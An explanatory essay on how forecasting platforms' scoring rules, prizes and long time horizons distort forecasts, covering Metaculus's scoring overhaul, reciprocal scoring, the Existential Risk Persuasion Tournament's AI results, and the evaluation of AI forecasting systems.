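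In July 2017, a group called Delphi Analytica published a deliberately deceptive poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. On PredictIt, where traders bet real money, shares in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. A political scientist quoted in the paper thought the pollsters mainly wanted notoriety and that moving the market was secondary. Sempere and Lawsen do not consider false information an urgent problem for forecasting sites, but they expect the risk to grow as prizes get larger.

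One of their remedies is to score groups. If a platform pays a team according to the accuracy of its joint forecast, the members gain by telling each other what they know, though they still gain nothing by telling other teams. The more ambitious remedy is a collaborative score:

*S* = α × Brier(forecaster) + β × Brier(combined forecast) − γ × Brier(prior)

Lower scores are better. This example sets α and β to 1 and leaves out the prior, a starting forecast that the organisers supply and no forecaster can affect. One person has evidence for a probability of 80%, her only rival forecasts 50%, and the combined forecast is the average of the two forecasts.

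| | Combined forecast | Her expected *S* | Her rival's expected *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the evidence private | 65% | 0.3425 | 0.4325 |
| She shares it and persuades him | 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sharing improves her score by 0.0225, so she should share if the platform pays her according to *S* itself. If the platform instead uses *S* to divide a fixed prize, her payment depends on her lead, which sharing reduces from 0.09 to zero. Sempere and Lawsen say the rule works only when *S* directly determines the payment. But the organisers then cannot know in advance how much they will owe, which makes it hard to persuade funders to support the scheme.

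Sempere and Lawsen call the rule proper and leave the proof to the reader, but it can also reward exaggeration. If the rival ignores her evidence, she can pull the average towards the truth by overstating her belief. In this example she believes 80%, but her best report is 86%. With 99 such rivals her best report would be about 80.3%, so the flaw matters mainly on questions with few forecasters.

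### Metaculus's 2023 overhaul

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with two scores. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind it. The Baseline score compares the forecaster with a chance prediction, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. Each score has its own leaderboard, and tournaments now use total Peer scores.

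| Ranking | Skipping questions with small expected gains | Copying the community prediction | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Accuracy (average Peer score) | can raise her average | usually earns points | costs points |
| Tournaments (total Peer score) | costs points | usually earns points | costs points |
| Baseline Accuracy (total Baseline score) | costs points | usually earns points | costs no points |

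The average brings back the problem in Theorem 3. If everyone else says 5% and the event is impossible, a forecaster who enters 0.1%, the lowest figure Metaculus allows, gets about +5. If her average is +20, that score lowers it. Metaculus conceded at the time that the Peer leaderboard might discourage "strategic users" from some questions. Since 2024, according to its *Medals FAQ*, the average has weighted each question by how long the forecaster had a prediction standing. Under the old formula, if someone averaging +20 over 40 questions joined another halfway through and did equally well from then on, her average fell to +19.8, whereas now it stays at +20. This removes the penalty for joining late, but a forecaster averaging +20 still has a reason to skip a question that would earn her only +5.

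Under baseline scoring, an honest forecaster never expects to lose points, but she expects to score far more on easy questions. If she correctly believes an event has a 97% chance of happening, she expects about +81 points. At 80% she expects about +28, and at 50% she expects zero, however much research it took to find out that the chances were even.

The overhaul strengthened the incentive to copy. A copier got zero under the old tournament score, but the community prediction has a positive average Peer score, as Metaculus explains in its FAQ. In the earlier example with forecasts of 20% and 60%, copying 40% earns 14 Peer points if the event happens and 6 if it does not. Metaculus knowingly accepted this because the community prediction is so hard to beat that most forecasters had negative scores under the old score, and many found this demoralising.

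Its main defence is the hidden period at the start of a question, when nobody can see the community prediction. Metaculus introduced this in November 2021, five months after Sempere and Lawsen's paper and two years before the overhaul. At first, tournaments counted participation only during the hidden period, so a simple copying bot could win nothing. A cleverer bot might enter 50% until the median appeared and then copy it. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would put such a bot in the bottom half.

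By 2023, Metaculus hid the median for two or three days by default. That may be enough for a two-week question, but it is less than 1% of a year-long one, and someone who copies the median can collect Peer and Baseline points for the rest of the year. Metaculus acknowledges that constant copying can earn decent scores. It could hide the median throughout, but it wants to publish a useful forecast while the question is open.

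Sharing information still lowers a forecaster's expected Peer score, because the Peer scores on each question sum to zero. The forecaster at 80% expects a score of +19 against a rival at 50%, but 0 if she persuades him to move to 80% too. Her Baseline score doesn't depend on other people's forecasts, but medals are awarded by rank, so a rival she helps may overtake her.

Metaculus now also gives medals for comments. It ranks users by an h-index, where a score of 10 requires ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. The medals give users a reason to comment that does not depend on beating anyone's forecast, but they reward comments that readers like, which may not be the ones that improve readers' forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen had warned that users might withhold upvotes from competitors if upvotes earned money. Medals carry no cash, so users are presumably less tempted to do this. It is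 unclear whether strong forecasters comment more than they did in 2021.

### Rules for bots

Metaculus's June 2025 competition rules make bots ineligible for prizes unless the competition allows them. People may use AI tools if the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. The rules also disqualify anyone who enters through several accounts, so they forbid the puppet accounts in Sempere and Lawsen's example.

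Metaculus has done more to prevent copying in its bot tournaments. In 2024 it hid the community prediction for the 24 hours each question was open. The precaution was worthwhile because the community prediction would have finished second in that year's last contest, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*. In spring 2026, when 173 bots competed, Metaculus also hid the forecasts of the professionals it used as a human benchmark.

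That tournament used "spot" Peer scores, which count only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, and ranked the bots by their total scores. Two bots had average scores high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. The Metaculus rules for 2026 also require a bot to post its reasoning with every forecast, though that reasoning may not be useful.

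Scoring forecasts at a single moment can also limit copying among people. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), Metaculus divides $10,000 according to the forecasts standing on 17 January. After that date, forecasters cannot improve their chances of a prize by copying the crowd or by updating when news arrives. Their later forecasts still count on the site's leaderboards.

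## Does the critique undermine forecasts on long-horizon AI questions?

In their 2021 paper, Sempere and Lawsen say little about forecasting AI. They discuss one AI tournament, Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress, which offered $50,000 in prizes. Its first round attracted very few forecasts, so the organisers required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. The other relevant case is a CSET-Foretell user who wrote that he would not care about his points in five years. His question was about antitrust suits, but many questions about AI milestones have the same structure.

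Most of the argument about AI comes from Sempere's later essay, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (November 2023), and only part of it concerns incentives. Sempere also raises two problems that a perfect scoring rule would not fix. He complains that AI questions rarely bear on a decision; the Metaculus tournament, for example, asked how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint server by 2030. He also suspects that forecasters often lack the right hypothesis, as when most observers failed to foresee large language models.

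### Early answers and late rewards

A question like "Will X happen by year Y?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Metaculus averages scores over a question's planned duration, which keeps honest forecasting optimal but shrinks scores when the event happens early. On its Baseline score, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens, and a forecast of 20% loses 132. If the event happens two years into a 20-year question, those scores shrink to a tenth, +6.8 and −13.2. A forecaster who dismissed a milestone that AI reached almost at once therefore loses very little, so the leaderboard is a poor record of who anticipated fast progress.

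Averaging also doesn't correct for when the points arrive. Suppose a question would resolve "yes" in year 2 or "no" in year 20, and a forecaster discounts future points at 5% a year. A point from "yes" is then worth 2.4 times as much to her as a point from "no". She should therefore state 38% when she believes 20%, by the weighting formula given earlier for early resolution. In the extreme case, if the CSET-Foretell user really gave no weight to points five years away, his best report was 100%, whatever he believed.

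If a question will resolve on the same date whichever answer is correct, delay reduces the reward for both answers equally. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, but they have less reason to work on their forecasts. At the same 5% discount rate, points due in 20 years are worth little more than a third of points due today. The incentive to update weakens even more. Correcting a forecast one week sooner improves a quarter of the score on a four-week question, but only about 0.1% of the score on a 20-year question.

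Forecasters may also leave before a question resolves. Sempere notes that hobbyists tend to drop out as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. Platforms close too. RAND, for example, closed the programme that had absorbed CSET-Foretell.

### Points in a changed world

Gil (2021) wrote in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that "dead people can't get paid". A self-interested forecaster should ignore any future in which humanity is extinct, because she won't be alive to benefit from her score. Sempere applies the same reasoning to good outcomes. If AI brings unimaginable wealth, a prize for having predicted it will be worth much less, so the forecaster gains by betting against it.

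The weighting formula gives the size of the distortion for a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and cares only about points.

| Value of a point if the event happens, relative to its value otherwise | Her best report |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 6% |
| A hundredth | 0.2% |
| Nothing | 0% |

Impatience has the opposite effect. If the forecaster who discounts at 5% a year also values points a quarter as much in the transformed world, she should report 13%. A reader of the published forecast doesn't know her discount rate or what she would do with the prize, so they can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

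Sempere adds that people may respond to a high published risk by preventing the disaster, as in the Ebola example, so even a selfless forecaster has to predict their response. The platform could ask for the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but it could not resolve that question if somebody acted.

### Track records and rare events

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. There is an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that the catastrophe doesn't happen in the first ten years, in which case the second forecaster has the better record. The chance that she still has the better record after 50 years is 36%.

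But her lead is tiny. Under the Brier score she gains 0.0004 on her rival in each quiet year, and when the catastrophe comes she loses 0.0396, which cancels 99 years of gains. The score is proper, so it favours the right person in expectation, but anyone who selects forecasters after ten years will probably select the wrong one, at least if rare events make up most of the record. On a leaderboard with hundreds of other questions, a total lead of 0.004 would hardly affect the ranking.

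Sempere worries more broadly that success on short questions teaches general habits. Forecasters learn from feedback on these questions that "things will change more slowly than you think". That is good advice for the next six months but may be bad advice for the next 20 years, and long questions resolve too late to correct forecasters who rely on it.

### Do unpaid forecasters care enough about points?

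Most forecasters are unpaid, and Gil observes that on Metaculus points often matter less to people than whether a question is interesting or important. This considerably weakens the case for deliberate misreporting. Suppose a forecaster values accuracy for its own sake equally whether or not the event happens, but values points only a quarter as much if it happens as if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 20%, her best report is 19% when points matter to her a tenth as much as accuracy, 14% when the two matter equally, and 6% when she cares only about points.

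Indifference to points doesn't make forecasters work harder. Sempere says they usually spend a fairly short time on research, partly because platforms pay badly or not at all. Indifference also doesn't prevent the wrong people from being selected as experts, since someone who predicts "no change" out of temperament can rise up the rankings without ever thinking about incentives. On a site full of hobbyists, neglected forecasts and badly chosen experts are probably bigger problems than dishonest probabilities.

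### What resolved AI questions show

In 2023, Metaculus examined its record on AI in response to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". It covered all the resolved questions in its AI categories, 64 yes-or-no and 88 that asked for a number or date, and weighted each forecast by how long it had stood. It scored the number and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This averages the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts implied by a distribution, such as whether the figure will be below 10, below 11 and so on. Lower is better for both scores.

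| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 number and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then extremizes the result. It beat the plain community prediction on yes-or-no questions and did slightly worse on the others. Metaculus explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the number and date questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had increased that overconfidence.

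The forecasts clearly contained information, but an uninformed guess is easy to beat. If 35% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes", someone who answered 35% every time would have scored 0.23. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated.

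The sample also provides little evidence about long horizons. Metaculus dates from 2015, so none of these questions can have been open for more than about eight years. A yes-or-no question due to close in 2040 could normally enter the sample only if the event had already happened, so an honest forecast of 20% would look like a mistake every time. Daniel Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. One dataset for testing AI forecasters included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way, so a system given the test's date could infer the answers to them.

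Newer results come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by then. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to outcomes that AI systems later achieved.

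| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy on short-horizon questions, and they gave these outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. If that selection favours people who predict little change, one would expect such a gap. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, which shows how well predicting little change can score over three years.

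Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general bias towards "no change" would have led them to underestimate progress. The four AI misses are also weaker evidence of such a bias than they seem, because all four depended on how fast language models improved.

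Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

The successes and misses don't show how incentives affect long-horizon forecasts. On a short question, the reward comes soon and in a world much like today's, so impatience and the risk that a prize will lose its value have little effect. A crowd could therefore do well on short questions and still give distorted forecasts for 2050. Forecasters can also underestimate a benchmark score out of ignorance rather than because of incentives. Accuracy on short questions is also a poor guide to whom to believe about the long run, since its correlations with beliefs about long-term risks in the tournament were all close to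 zero.

A platform could test for incentive effects without waiting decades. It could randomly assign forecasters to receive either a flat fee today or a payment based on their score at resolution, then compare the two groups' probabilities.

Sempere's own review found very little evidence on long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. However, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) reports that experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on 25-year forecasts. Predicting no change works best for slow-moving variables, so this result may not carry over to AI.

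### Proxies, bundles and chained forecasts

The obvious remedy for a distant question is to ask about something nearer. Forecasters who answer a question about next year's AI systems are rewarded soon, in a world that is still familiar, but the question helps only if its answer bears on the distant outcome. Sempere shows how quickly a promising proxy can become ambiguous. For example, it is hard to measure how much computation a dollar buys when an AI company raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays the same money back to them for chips and data centres. Analysts also disagree about what counts as one operation.

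An organisation can instead collect long-range forecasts and give more weight to people who do well on short questions. Sempere calls this a "Faustian bargain", because people who are good at short questions may not be good at long-range ones. The tournament's near-zero correlations suggest that the weighting would barely change the answer, though they don't show that it would fail.

CSET's *Future Indices* combined several overlapping questions into an index of what policymakers cared about. This approach suits a term like "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), for which the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions. A bundle reduces the damage from any one bad definition, but it takes more work to write, and near-identical questions are dull to answer. Gil adds that having many questions spreads forecasters' limited attention thinly.

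A platform can also ask forecasters to predict what another group will say a year from now about an event decades away. Payment arrives within a year and barely depends on whether the event happens, so impatience and the devalued prize matter much less. But if a forecaster believes 20% and expects the later group to say 10%, her best answer is 10%. A chain of such forecasts can bring in new evidence as it arrives, but it cannot correct an error that every later group will share. Sempere also warns that each link adds work for the organisers.

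### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea without waiting for questions to resolve. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that the best way to predict the forecast of a competent group that is trying hard is usually to work out the right answer.

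Forecasters can also agree in other ways. In their example, three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and that anyone else who does it will reach the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

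Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast quantities such as oil prices and coronavirus cases about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes on Brier scores, another competed on reciprocal scores, and a control group received no reward for accuracy. The median error score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. Lower is better, and the unit is the spread of scores in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole distribution, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = 0.03).

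The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than a long-range tournament would. Participants had to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who could be expected to know more than they did. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this gave participants a stronger incentive to be truthful than predicting people of similar skill would have. The questions also resolved within a month, so the panel had useful experience with similar ones.

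Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster may expect the other group to be biased or to lack her information. They recommend large teams that share evidence freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a given article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams make missed articles less likely, but they don't correct for assumptions that everyone shares. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 had believed AI had a 20% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Under reciprocal scoring against other superforecasters, she would have scored best by saying about 2%.

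Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, called ordinary forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. They proposed supplementing them with reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict others' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament. People who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to be accurate on short-horizon questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-horizon ones. The method removes the incentives that come from delay and from a changed world, but the result depends heavily on who is on the panel, and organisers choose panels largely by their members' records on short-horizon questions.

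### How forecasting compares with the alternatives

Sempere concludes that forecasting "does OK" compared with other ways of anticipating AI, such as books, think-tank reports, mathematical models, online debate and deference to prominent intellectuals. He thinks none of them is currently great. He expects forecasting to do worse than a brilliant theorist on a good day, but thinks punditry may have even worse faults than forecasting. He bases this on experience and offers no head-to-head test. Comparing forecasting with its alternatives is still sensible, because a pundit's claims about 2050 take just as long to check and usually include no probability that anyone could score.

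### AI forecasters

Alexander reports that by November 2026, AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. These systems are usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides its research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

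Software like this largely removes the problem of effort, because it does the work today without the promise of a prize in 2040. Its owner can also rerun the question whenever news arrives, and it has no career incentive to finish in the top three. But the agreement between the three forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, for the same reason that reciprocal scoring can fail. In the first system's explanation, the target is also a very high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so its 7% may largely leave out such acceleration, the scenario that matters most for a forecast about 2040.

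The incentive problem then moves to the people who train and choose the systems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues cite Sempere and Lawsen on prizes for the top few and apply the point to rankings of AI systems. Suppose that many questions depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow, each equally likely, and that each event has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. A system that honestly forecasts 50% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that assumes fast progress and forecasts 90% on every question scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, but it easily beats the honest system half the time. A buyer who picks the winner from a large field will tend to pick a lucky, overconfident system, even if nobody designed it to gamble. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether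 language models behaved this way in 2025, because the models' answers were not very consistent with one another.

Ranking forecasting systems by average Brier score also undervalues skill on rare events. In one of the paper's examples, half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. A system that predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions scores 0.125. A system that knows only the base rate for rare events but has moderate skill on the 50% questions scores about 0.10, which ranks higher because lower Brier scores are better. Someone who wanted forecasts of AI catastrophe would have preferred the first system.

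Paleka and colleagues recommend testing each system on several separate periods, so that one lucky guess about an election or a pandemic cannot decide the ranking. This is harder for AI progress, because AI has improved rapidly in every recent period. A system that has learned to expect rapid improvement will look skilled in all of them, and the tests will not show how it would handle a slowdown.
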